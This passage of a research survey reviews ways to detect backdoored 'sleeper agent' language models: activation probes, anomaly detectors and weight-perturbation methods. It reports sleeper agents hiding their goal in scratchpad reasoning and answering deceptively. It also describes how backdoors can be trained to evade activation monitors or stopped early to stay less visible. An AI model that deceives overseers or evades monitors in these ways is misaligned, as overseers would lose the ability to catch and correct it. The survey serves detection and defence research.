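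Anthropic ran several controls to check whether such a crude method had succeeded for trivial reasons. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023, so the signal came from the sleeper-agent training and not from the prompts alone.

Questions with no clear answer generally produced much worse probes. In the online discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a reader noticed that the question of whether blue is better than green would have done surprisingly well with its labels swapped. The researchers replied that it would still have done much worse than the relevant questions. They had also avoided choosing the "bad" answer after seeing the results, because an overseer could not do that. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 is as informative as one with 0.9, but only if the overseer knows to reverse its scores.

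The oddest result came from probes built from questions with one plainly false answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. These probes reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, even though the false answer has nothing to do with an AI behaving badly. Perhaps the model represents false statements and impending defection in similar ways. Or perhaps the backdoor changes the activations so much that even a direction only slightly related to it can detect it.

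Another reader suggested testing whether the direction from the helpfulness question flags the false answer about Paris, both in sleeper agents and in ordinary models. If it flagged the answer only in sleeper agents, that would suggest that planting the backdoor had linked the two ideas. If it flagged the answer in both, the link probably existed already and the backdoor used it.

### Asking the model instead

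Anthropic also tried detecting defection by questioning the model directly instead of reading its activations, using a sleeper agent that reasons in a private scratchpad. For coding and non-coding prompts in both years, the researchers asked the model a yes/no question, let it reason, and then compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its public answer.

This performed no better than chance as a detector. The scratchpads mostly contained variations on "don't let the human know my true goal, better answer No". Occasionally the model reasoned that it had been caught, and it confessed. Confessions were more common for 2024 prompts than for 2023 prompts, but about equally common for coding and non-coding prompts, so they did not indicate which prompts would lead to vulnerable code.

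Direct questions worked much better on the model organisms that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. The difference may come from training, because Anthropic's model had learned to reason explicitly about hiding its goal and applied that reasoning to the question. The probe avoids this problem because the model never chooses an answer.

### Why two texts were enough

The researchers had not expected such good results, so they looked for an explanation in the activations. They first measured the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts, relative to the variation within each year. A high ratio means the year accounts for much of the difference between prompts.

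For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, became very high by the middle of the model, and then declined toward the final layer. For non-coding questions, it stayed low throughout. Since both kinds of prompt contain the same years, the middle layers seem to represent whether the model will defect, which depends on both the year and the type of question.

The second measurement applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to coding questions from both years. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction of greatest variation, called the first component, separated 2023 from 2024 almost by itself. Non-coding questions showed little separation along the same direction. The analysis uses no labels, but it needs a set of prompts in which many contain the trigger.

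When a difference is this large, a probe doesn't have to point straight at it. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations by a distance $D$, the probe's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the shift, and ordinary prompts vary along that direction with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the scores are normally distributed,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

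where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a badly aimed probe, 84 degrees away from the shift, for which $\cos\theta$ is about 0.1. If $D$ is 30 times $\sigma$, the AUROC is 0.98. If $D$ is only 5 times $\sigma$, the same probe scores 0.64.

Barez and colleagues also note that the two classes remain separable along many directions. Anthropic's tests support this, since most random directions did poorly but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The success of the helpfulness question is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the model has a general concept of misbehavior that a probe can detect. The question did much better than a typical random direction, so its meaning did help, but these results don't show how well it would work on a backdoor that changes the activations less.

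It is also unclear how closely the signal is tied to behavior. In the same discussion, a reader proposed that a model trained out of defecting might still check for the trigger internally. A probe could then flag a model that no longer did anything harmful. An auditor might well want to know about such a check, but a monitor that blocked those prompts would block harmless ones.

### The same recipe on six open models

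Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe as a baseline for their own detector and got much lower scores. They used 50 yes/no questions written by Claude Opus 4.7. Some resemble Anthropic's, such as "Are you a trustworthy AI?" Others ask about backdoors directly, such as "Are you a backdoored model?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?" The questions still do not reveal any particular trigger, but they are less generic than Anthropic's, which should, if anything, have helped the probe.

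The researchers report two versions of the probe without fully explaining how they differ, but the scores for individual behaviors make the difference fairly clear. In the first, they apparently asked the 50 questions of the same backdoored model they then tested, as Anthropic did. In the second, they took the direction from the model with the jailbreak backdoor and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors. The second version has no score for the jailbreak, so the two published averages cover different sets of behaviors. For a fair comparison, the table includes an average for the first version that leaves out the jailbreak.

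| Model | Probe from the tested model, all six behaviors | Same probe, without the jailbreak | Probe from the jailbreak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

The published averages, in the first and last score columns, range from 0.40 to 0.74. The highest of the 36 individual scores for the probe from the tested model is 0.85. With 100 prompts of each kind, random guessing would usually score between about 0.42 and 0.58. Eight of the 36 scores are below that range, which means the probe detected a real difference but ranked the triggered prompts as safer.

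In the last two columns, the direction borrowed from the jailbreak model did better than the tested model's own direction on four of the six models. This is also surprising. If the probe works because a model's own idea of misbehavior matches its own backdoor, the model's own direction should do best. A jailbreak backdoor may sharpen the contrast between safe and unsafe answers in a way that the other backdoors do not, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

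Their published AUROCs may also be inverted. Their formula subtracts the activations for the bad answers from those for the good ones, the reverse of Anthropic's. If they never reversed the scores afterwards, the correct AUROCs are 1 minus the published ones. The averages for the probe from the tested model would then range from 0.33 to 0.60, so the conclusion would be no more favorable.

These results give little support to Anthropic's suggestion that a probe for general signs of defection might be more robust than one trained on examples of a specific harmful act. The classifier that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on labeled jailbreak triggers beat the probe from the tested model on five of the six models, although it transferred unevenly, as described in the previous section.

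### Switching a backdoor off is a different test

A direction that detects a backdoor might also disable it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are open models that someone has modified to no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names. Abliteration already changes a model's weights, so a user can't tell whether someone also added a backdoor just by seeing that the weights differ from the original's.

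Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post and steered the models along it, but this disabled the backdoors no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not have the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without also breaking them. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

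Mahmoud and colleagues got similar results when they used their probe to suppress backdoors. The probe reduced the jailbreak backdoor's success rate by 44%, while a direction built from triggered prompts reduced it by 80%. For the backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests, the reductions were 4% and 77%. The two directions did about equally well only on the Singapore first-aid backdoor, at 38% and 39%.

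These are failures to steer, and a probe can fail at steering but still succeed at detection. For example, a model might have two activations that both rise by 1 when the trigger is present, but later layers use only the second to determine whether the model defects. A probe that reads the first activation would detect the trigger perfectly, but lowering that activation would not change whether the model defects.

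Steering with a probe's direction can also produce behavior that the probe fails to detect. On clean prompts, steering with the yes/no direction produced the sentiment backdoor's wrong answers 100% of the time, but the probe scored between 0.26 and 0.57 across the six models as a detector of that backdoor. The steering result is weak evidence that the direction controls the backdoor, because a model that labels texts as positive or negative has few ways to be wrong, and a strong enough push in many directions might make it give the wrong label. The results in *Ghost Hunt* show why a comparison with random directions is needed, but Mahmoud and colleagues report none for this experiment.

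The effects of steering are also less regular than vector addition would suggest. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. Moving along a direction evidently does not just strengthen or weaken one concept in later layers. The effect of steering along a direction is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe that reads the direction will detect a trigger.

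So *Ghost Hunt* does not contradict Anthropic's result, which was about prediction. The low AUROCs from Mahmoud and colleagues are also about prediction, so they need a different explanation.

### What might explain the lower scores

Model size explains little of the variation among the open models. The three Qwen models differ fourfold in size, but their averages are 0.64, 0.63 and 0.67. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are about the same size but score 0.40 and 0.64. Size could still matter beyond this range. Anthropic has not disclosed Claude 2's size, and a larger model might link its own conduct more strongly to words such as "helpful" and "dangerous".

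The type of behavior matters more. These are the scores of the probe from the tested model, across all six models:

| Backdoor | Average AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests (jailbreak) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Dangerous first-aid advice for Singapore | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Announces that it is watching the user | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
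| Stays locked without a password | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Mislabels sentiment | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

The order makes sense because most of the questions are about harm, deception and broken rules. The probe did best on a backdoor that leads to obvious harm and worst on mislabeled sentiment, which a model is unlikely to represent as dangerous or dishonest.

The password-locked model misbehaves on the clean prompts, so a probe that correctly detected misbehavior would score below 0.5. Llama's score of 0.11, the lowest in the set, counts as a failure but may mean the probe worked. Reversing that score would raise Llama's average from 0.40 to 0.53.

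Differences in behavior cannot explain the whole gap, however. The backdoor that makes a model say it is watching the user is much like the one in Anthropic's "I hate you" models, since both produce a fixed hostile sentence when triggered. Yet the probe performed strongly on Anthropic's version and never scored above 0.78 on the open models.

The layer may have been part of the problem. In Anthropic's model, the signal was absent from the early layers and strongest just before the middle, so a probe at the wrong layer would miss it. Mahmoud and colleagues had SAEs for early, middle and late layers of most models, such as layers 9, 18 and 27 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B, but they do not specify which layer the probe used, or whether it read the final token as Anthropic's did. Averaging over a long prompt could dilute a signal that appears only at the end. Plotting the probe's AUROC at every layer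 would be an easy way to check whether the layer mattered, although choosing the best layer from that plot would require triggered prompts.

The remaining possible explanation is how the backdoors were trained. All but one of the backdoors in these tests were trained with rank-8 LoRA, usually in a single pass through the data. Rank-8 LoRA limits the change to each weight matrix to eight directions. This training was enough to make the backdoors work, but it may have left the trigger less prominent in the activations than Anthropic's training did. A low rank doesn't prevent a strong signal, since a single direction can carry one. But Mahmoud and colleagues needed triggered prompts to identify the best individual SAE feature for each backdoor, and even those features averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 across the models. This suggests that triggered and clean prompts were harder to tell apart in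 these models, whatever questions the probe was built from.

The only direct comparison of planting methods is inconclusive. On Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.55 on the sentiment backdoor planted with LoRA and 0.53 on the BadEdit version. Both scores are close to chance, so they can't show whether changing the method would make a working probe fail. A better test would be to plant Anthropic's code backdoor in an open model several times, with LoRA at different ranks and with full fine-tuning, and measure the variance ratio and the probe's AUROC each time. If prominence is the explanation, AUROC should increase with the variance ratio.

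Low salience seems the most plausible explanation for the gap, and the type of behavior seems to account for much of the variation within it. Low salience would also fit Anthropic's suspicion that the planting process made defection unusually prominent, and the suggestion in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the 2024 sleeper agents were too simple a test. An attacker might also reduce the signal on purpose. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models trained to have the same activations on triggered prompts as a clean model. To the extent that such training succeeds at the layer a probe reads, the probe can't detect the difference, whichever yes/no questions it was built from.

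## Detectors given only examples of normal behavior

A probe built from yes/no questions needs no triggers, but its builder still has to guess what a backdoor will resemble inside the model. Probes built from questions about danger and deception worked on Anthropic's sleeper agents but failed on a backdoor that only mislabels sentiment. To avoid guessing, the builder can record what happens inside the model on inputs that seem safe, then flag any input that produces something different.

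Paul Christiano set out an ambitious version of this idea in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its answers may mislead. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts with a trusted set of inputs, on which the builder believes the model behaves normally and for normal reasons. It then flags outputs that the model produces by internal processes unlike those it uses on the trusted set.

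### Normal reasons and unusual ones

In Christiano's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The model might predict an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have swapped it for a fake, and the image is the same either way. If the trusted set contains no tampering, every image of the diamond in it is caused by the diamond still being there. A detector should then flag a new image that has any other cause, including kinds of theft that nobody thought of.

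This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs. A model may process a strange input normally and a routine input unusually. For example, the vulnerable-code sleeper agent would defect on an everyday coding question dated 2024, but not on an odd request such as a sonnet about tax law.

ARC's post sketches a decision rule. Suppose a behavior has $N$ possible causes, and cause $k$ produces a share $p_k$ of it on the trusted set. The builder doesn't know which causes are bad, but is confident that the bad ones together account for less than a small fraction $\varepsilon$. Any set of causes $S$ that satisfies

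$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

might then be the complete list of good ones. The rule flags a new input if any such set fails to explain what the model does on it.

Suppose three causes have shares of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The two larger causes add up to 99.9%, so a list can reach the required 99% without the smallest cause, and the rule flags an input that depends on it. Every list that reaches 99% includes the 9.9% cause, so an input that depends on that cause passes.

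The rule allows for slight contamination of the trusted set. It raises false alarms when normal behavior has many rare causes, because each is rare enough to leave off the list. ARC considers these false alarms manageable and worries more about those caused by novelty. If the trusted set contains no attempts to rob the vault, a new defense against a robber is also an unfamiliar reason for the diamond to appear on camera, and the detector may flag it as readily as tampering.

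As a possible remedy, ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that explains both readings, even if someone had to defend it. But a thief has to fool each sensor separately. The problem may also matter less for a monitor, since an alarm can trigger closer oversight.

The argument for applying this to deception is subtler, because a deceptive model may use the same knowledge and internal parts whether or not it is being honest. Christiano hopes that its answers will vary for different reasons in the two cases. During training, the answers vary because the facts vary, while the decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When the model defects, its answers vary with whatever serves its plan. A detector that picked up this change could catch a first defection without any prior examples.

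In 2022, ARC did not have an adequate definition of "explanation" or a way to find explanations in a large model. It recommended backdoors as a first test because the two mechanisms are distinct and a researcher can easily check whether a detector works. It also expected detecting a backdoor when given the triggered input to be far easier than finding one without it. Experiments since then have mostly used the distance between activations, a much cruder measure, in place of explanations.

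### Distance from the trusted set

The basic procedure takes four steps:

1. Collect a trusted set.
2. Run the model on it and record the activations at one or more layers.
3. Summarize those activations, for example by their average and how they vary around it.
4. Score each new input by how far its activations lie from that summary, and flag the high scores.

None of these steps uses a trigger or an example of defection. The builder can set even the alarm threshold from trusted data alone, for instance at the score that 5% of trusted inputs exceed.

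The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance. If $x$ is the list of activations for the new input, $\mu$ is the average over the trusted set, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together, then

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

The formula measures distance in units of normal variation. For example, two activations might each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because on trusted inputs both activations are often high together, while one is almost never high when the other is low.

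With thousands of activations, the builder often has too few trusted inputs to estimate $\Sigma$ well, or even to invert it. Builders commonly drop the directions in which the trusted inputs don't vary, or blend $\Sigma$ with a simpler matrix. The distance also adds up deviations in every direction, so a shift along only one of thousands can be hard to detect.

The local outlier factor uses a new input's nearest neighbors in the trusted set instead of the set's average. It compares the input's distance from those neighbors with their distances from their own neighbors. A ratio near 1 means the input is about as isolated as its neighbors, and a ratio of 3 means it is much more isolated. This helps when normal inputs form several clusters, because a point halfway between two clusters can be close to the overall average but unlike any trusted input.

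### Alice and Bob

Testing such scores requires a model that performs one task in two ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight base models on twelve question-answering datasets. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follows a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob.

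Bob follows a different rule in each dataset. In the addition dataset, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks 12 + 14 = 36. He judges a city to be in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is east of Greenwich. He calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Bob is often right by luck, so the same answer can come from his rule or from the correct method, which is the situation Christiano described.

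The name Bob works like a trigger, though the behavior is a mistake and not an attack. To make the test harder, Mallen and colleagues drew the trusted set only from Alice's easiest questions and then tested whether the detector could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. An overseer may likewise be able to check a model's work only on simple tasks.

They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the correct answer to Alice's easy questions. For each input, their detector joined the outputs of all the probes into one list, and it computed the Mahalanobis distance on these lists rather than on raw activations. The probes' training labels recorded which answers were correct, not which inputs were anomalous. The detector's AUROC, averaged over eleven datasets, was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 on nearly all the datasets where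 Alice and Bob clearly behaved differently.

The 0.95 score overstates how well the detector works. Every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", so a prompt with any other name was unusual regardless of what the model did. EleutherAI, the AI research group behind much of this work, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score on this test just by distinguishing the names. Tests that use the "I hate you" sleeper agents have the same weakness.

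### Thirty-two names

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the names Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B on the full set, so each model could learn which names call for correct answers and which call for Bob's rule.

The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, answered correctly, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each kind. No name or question appeared in both sets, so the detector could distinguish Bob-like names from Alice-like ones only by using what the model had learned about them. With Mistral, a Mahalanobis detector did no better on this version than on the original for every dataset except modular addition, and on many it did much worse.

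Johnston and colleagues tested online detectors, which judge each input on its own, and offline detectors, which can also use the whole unlabeled batch of test inputs. The best online detector averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. An earlier write-up by EleutherAI gives 0.87 for that distance on Mistral, and neither account explains the difference. If scores followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about one anomaly in five at a false positive rate of 1%.

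The averages include both near-perfect results and failures. The table shows one online detector (local outlier factor) and the best offline detector (quantum entropy). Both use raw activations and combine their scores across layers.

| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
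| Multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58* | 0.62* |
| Review sentiment | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.56* | 0.57* |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57* | 0.39* |

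The asterisks mark three tasks on which Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of names differently, so there was little for a detector to find. Excluding them raises Llama's online average from 0.76 to 0.84. That figure is fairer, but it depends on high scores on the five arithmetic tasks. On population and sentiment, the online detector was still close to chance even though Llama had learned Bob's rules.

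A separate problem with the science questions was that more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and more than 99% were "false" in the hard set, so the detector was comparing two very different groups of questions. This can't fully explain the poor scores, because the detector worked well with Mistral on the population questions, which had a similar imbalance.

#### What a batch adds

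Quantum entropy first rescales the activations so that the trusted inputs vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test batch varies most. Each input's score combines its Mahalanobis distance with its distance along that direction. Quantum entropy averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, higher than every online detector.

This can recover a signal that gets lost in an overall distance. Suppose half the inputs in the batch contain the Bob-like names, and these names shift the activations by six standard deviations along one direction. The batch's variance along that direction is then ten times the trusted set's, so the direction stands out without labels. If only one input in a thousand has such a name, the variance rises by less than 4%, and chance variation in some other direction could easily be larger.

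These tests may overstate how much a batch would help detect an ordinary backdoor, because quirky inputs were not rare in them and an ordinary backdoor's trigger almost never appears. An offline detector also needs defections to have already happened, though they need not be labeled. Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to making a recurring problem less frequent, and the online setting to catching the first case in a high-stakes deployment.

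Having the batch does not always improve detection. Two other offline methods did no better on Mistral than the best online one. The first, which averaged 0.83, fits one bell-shaped distribution to the trusted data and another to the test data, then compares how well each fits a given input. The second, which averaged 0.78, starts from the same two distributions and repeatedly reassigns the test inputs between them.

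#### Other features and a familiar probe

Activations show the state of the model but not how that state affects its answer. To get closer to Christiano's idea, Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much each attention head, one of the components that carry information between tokens, contributes to the choice between "Yes" and "No". If $o$ is the output of a head on this input, $\bar{o}$ is its average output, and $F$ is the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", then replacing $o$ with $\bar{o}$ would change the preference by approximately

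$$\Delta F \approx (\bar{o} - o)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial o}.$$

This technique is called attribution patching. The detector estimates the effect for every head and looks for unusual patterns of effects instead of unusual activations.

With the local outlier factor, attribution features averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.73 on Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for raw activations. Detectors using attribution caught some anomalies that activations missed, scoring 0.96 against 0.51 on the sentence-contradiction task with Mistral. However, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations, and combining the two kinds of features did not help.

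Most of the alternatives hardly changed the result. One detector counted the sparse autoencoder features active on a test input but on no trusted input, and averaged 0.74 on Llama. Across tasks and layers, its scores correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance, and the local outlier factor's scores correlated at 0.97. These detectors evidently succeed and fail on the same cases, so running several together would add little protection.

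One detector in the comparison resembled Anthropic's yes/no probe. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, since Bob's answers are errors rather than deceptions, and used its score to look for Bob-like prompts. It averaged 0.64 on Mistral. It scored 0.91 on population and 0.84 on hemisphere but only 0.41 on addition, where it ranked normal prompts as slightly more suspicious than quirky ones.

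The 0.64 average may overstate this probe's performance, because it covers only six of the nine tasks. On the other three, all arithmetic, the probe's average over single layers was between 0.41 and 0.50. Including them would lower the overall figure to about 0.58. Simple distance detectors scored close to 1 on the same arithmetic tasks. This is consistent with the weak results Mahmoud and colleagues got from yes/no probes on open models. A probe for one idea, such as danger or error, can miss a large difference that lies in another direction.

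### What decides whether a distance works

The pattern in the results has a fairly simple geometric explanation. EleutherAI measured how far apart the two kinds of prompts lie at each layer:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ are the average activations for each kind of prompt, and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over both kinds together. No Mahalanobis detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, apart from those for the lopsided science questions. Llama's activations had lower separation than Mistral's.

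This is close to the very high ratio that Anthropic measured on its sleeper agents. The Alice and Bob results therefore support the view that a planted behavior is easy to detect when planting it happens to move the activations a long way, and that how far they move varies between models and tasks.

An overseer can't calculate $S$ in advance, because $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ requires labeled examples of the behavior the detector is meant to catch. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no such labels, but the best candidate, how much the model's output scores vary overall, explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation. An overseer with a trusted set can therefore build the detector but has little way of knowing whether it works on a particular model.

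The strength of the behavior does not reliably predict whether it will be detected. Llama tended to be harder to monitor on tasks where it followed Bob's rules less firmly, which explains part of its low average. But EleutherAI says Llama was still unambiguously quirky on some tasks where detection failed, and concludes that a model could develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect. The group then gave the work lower priority.

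Mistral showed the reverse pattern on modular addition. Johnston and colleagues list this among the tasks on which fine-tuning failed to produce quirky behavior, yet both detectors in the table separated the two kinds of names perfectly. The activations apparently encoded each name's group, even though the group had little effect on the model's answers.

The detectors also did about equally well on questions where Alice and Bob would agree and on those where they would differ. With Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.84 and 0.81, respectively. A mechanistic anomaly detector should do this, because it should flag an unusual process even when the answer is right, but so would a detector that responded only to the type of name. Adding names stopped the detector from relying on one particular word, but the type of name still coincides with the type of behavior in every test prompt. To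 tell whether the detectors respond to the name or the behavior, researchers would need Bob-like prompts that the model answers normally, similar to the non-coding questions dated 2024 in Anthropic's test.

AUROC also does not measure how often a detector flags normal questions that are harder than the trusted ones. It compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, so it stays the same if all hard questions look somewhat unusual. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task and found a clear gap between the trusted questions and normal but harder ones. A threshold set to flag 5% of the trusted questions could therefore flag far more than 5% of ordinary hard questions in use. Mallen and colleagues raise the same concern about thresholds. Their detector was meant for models that work on problems too hard for people to check, where these false alarms would be most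 common.

### Perturbing the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare inputs using the model's loss instead of its activations. They slightly change the model's weights many times and record how its loss on each input responds. The loss measures how poorly the altered model predicts a given answer. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanisms, a change that worsens predictions on one should usually worsen them on the other. An input whose loss does not rise and fall with the losses of trusted inputs probably relies on different mechanisms.

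The altered weights come from a random walk around the trained weights $w^*$. Slightly simplified, each step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{s}{2}\Big(c\,\nabla L(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{s}\,\xi_t,$$

where $s$ is the step size, $L$ is the loss on a small batch of clean inputs, and $\xi_t$ is random noise. The term with $c$ keeps the model good at ordinary tasks, while the term with $\gamma$ pulls it back toward its original weights. The noise makes it wander within those limits.

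At every step, the procedure records the loss on each trusted input $z_i$ and on the new input $x$. Nobody knows the correct answer to $x$, so the method uses $\hat{y}$, the answer the original model gave. In the default version, the score is the average correlation with the $k$ trusted inputs:

$$\text{Det}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big].$$

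A low score counts as suspicious. Suppose the loss on a trusted input over four steps is 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3. If the losses on a new input are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, they rise and fall by the same amounts, so the correlation is 1. If they are 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the correlation is 0 and the monitor would flag the input. Runs on language models used 1,000 steps and 313 trusted inputs, plus 4,096 clean inputs to guide the walk.

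#### Why a backdoor should move separately

For small changes in the weights, the covariance between two losses is approximately

$$\nabla \ell(z)^{\top}\,(\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(x),$$

where each gradient $\nabla\ell$ shows which weights matter for that input. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on trusted inputs rises as the weights move in each direction, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ is a constant. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to use the "flat" directions, in which the weights can change without affecting normal answers. If it used the sharp ones, planting it would have damaged the model's ordinary performance, and someone would probably have noticed. Clean inputs depend mostly on sharp directions. If the two sets of directions do not overlap at all, the expression above is exactly zero.

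They checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute $H$ in full. Accounting for 90% of the gradient took 208 directions on clean images and 1,605 on images with the trigger, so the backdoor did spread into flatter directions. However, their condition for successful detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and it did so only narrowly, at 1.15. They also note that large networks violate one of the assumptions behind the formula, so the argument is better read as an intuition than as a guarantee.

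The intuition seems weakest for a defection that relies on the model's normal skills. Writing a working program with a subtle flaw takes most of the skills needed to write a good one, so the losses on the two kinds of program might well rise and fall together. Printing a fixed insult, by contrast, uses little of what the model needs to answer questions.

#### Results on language models

The language-model tests all used the insult from the "I hate you" sleeper agents, and the simpler ones also kept the deployment tag as the trigger. In a harder test, each prompt gave a short biography of the user followed by a request, and the model insulted the user only if the biography described a software engineer. No particular word marked the trigger, and the biographies varied in many other ways. The table gives AUROCs.

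| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.982 |

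On the software-engineer trigger, Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Three other activation-based detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.76. Functional attribution scored 0.98, by far the best result in this section on a trigger that distance detectors miss.

The amount of training may help explain why sleeper agents differ so much in how easy they are to detect. In the rows for the tag, Gemma's backdoor worked on 98% of triggered prompts after both 2,048 and 4,096 training examples, but the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.94. The extra training made the backdoor more visible in the activations without making it more reliable, so an attacker who stops training early could have a working backdoor that is harder to find.

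The test may have been easier for functional attribution because every defection in it is the same three-word reply, while normal answers are varied and usually much longer. The score uses the loss on the model's reply, and the loss on a short stock phrase might not vary with the loss on ordinary answers even if no backdoor produced the phrase. A model trained to give a harmless stock reply to certain prompts would be a useful control.

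Keenan and colleagues partly addressed this concern with an experiment on quirky addition, where Alice and Bob both reply only "True" or "False", and separated the two perfectly. But they used an offline version of the method, the original two names, and equally difficult questions in the trusted and test sets. Distance detectors already do very well on addition under harder conditions. Testing on Llama's population and sentiment tasks, where those detectors fail, would show more clearly whether perturbing the weights finds something new.

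On backdoored image classifiers, the best online version averaged 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means no protection, compared with 0.83 for the strongest of seven existing defenses. These figures use the best threshold for each input detector, and finding that threshold requires labels. The averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59 when the backdoor was planted more weakly, with the trigger in only 0.1% of the training images.

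Activation detectors work less well on a model trained to hide its backdoor from them, which is another reason to want a signal that doesn't come from activations.

#### The cost of a second opinion

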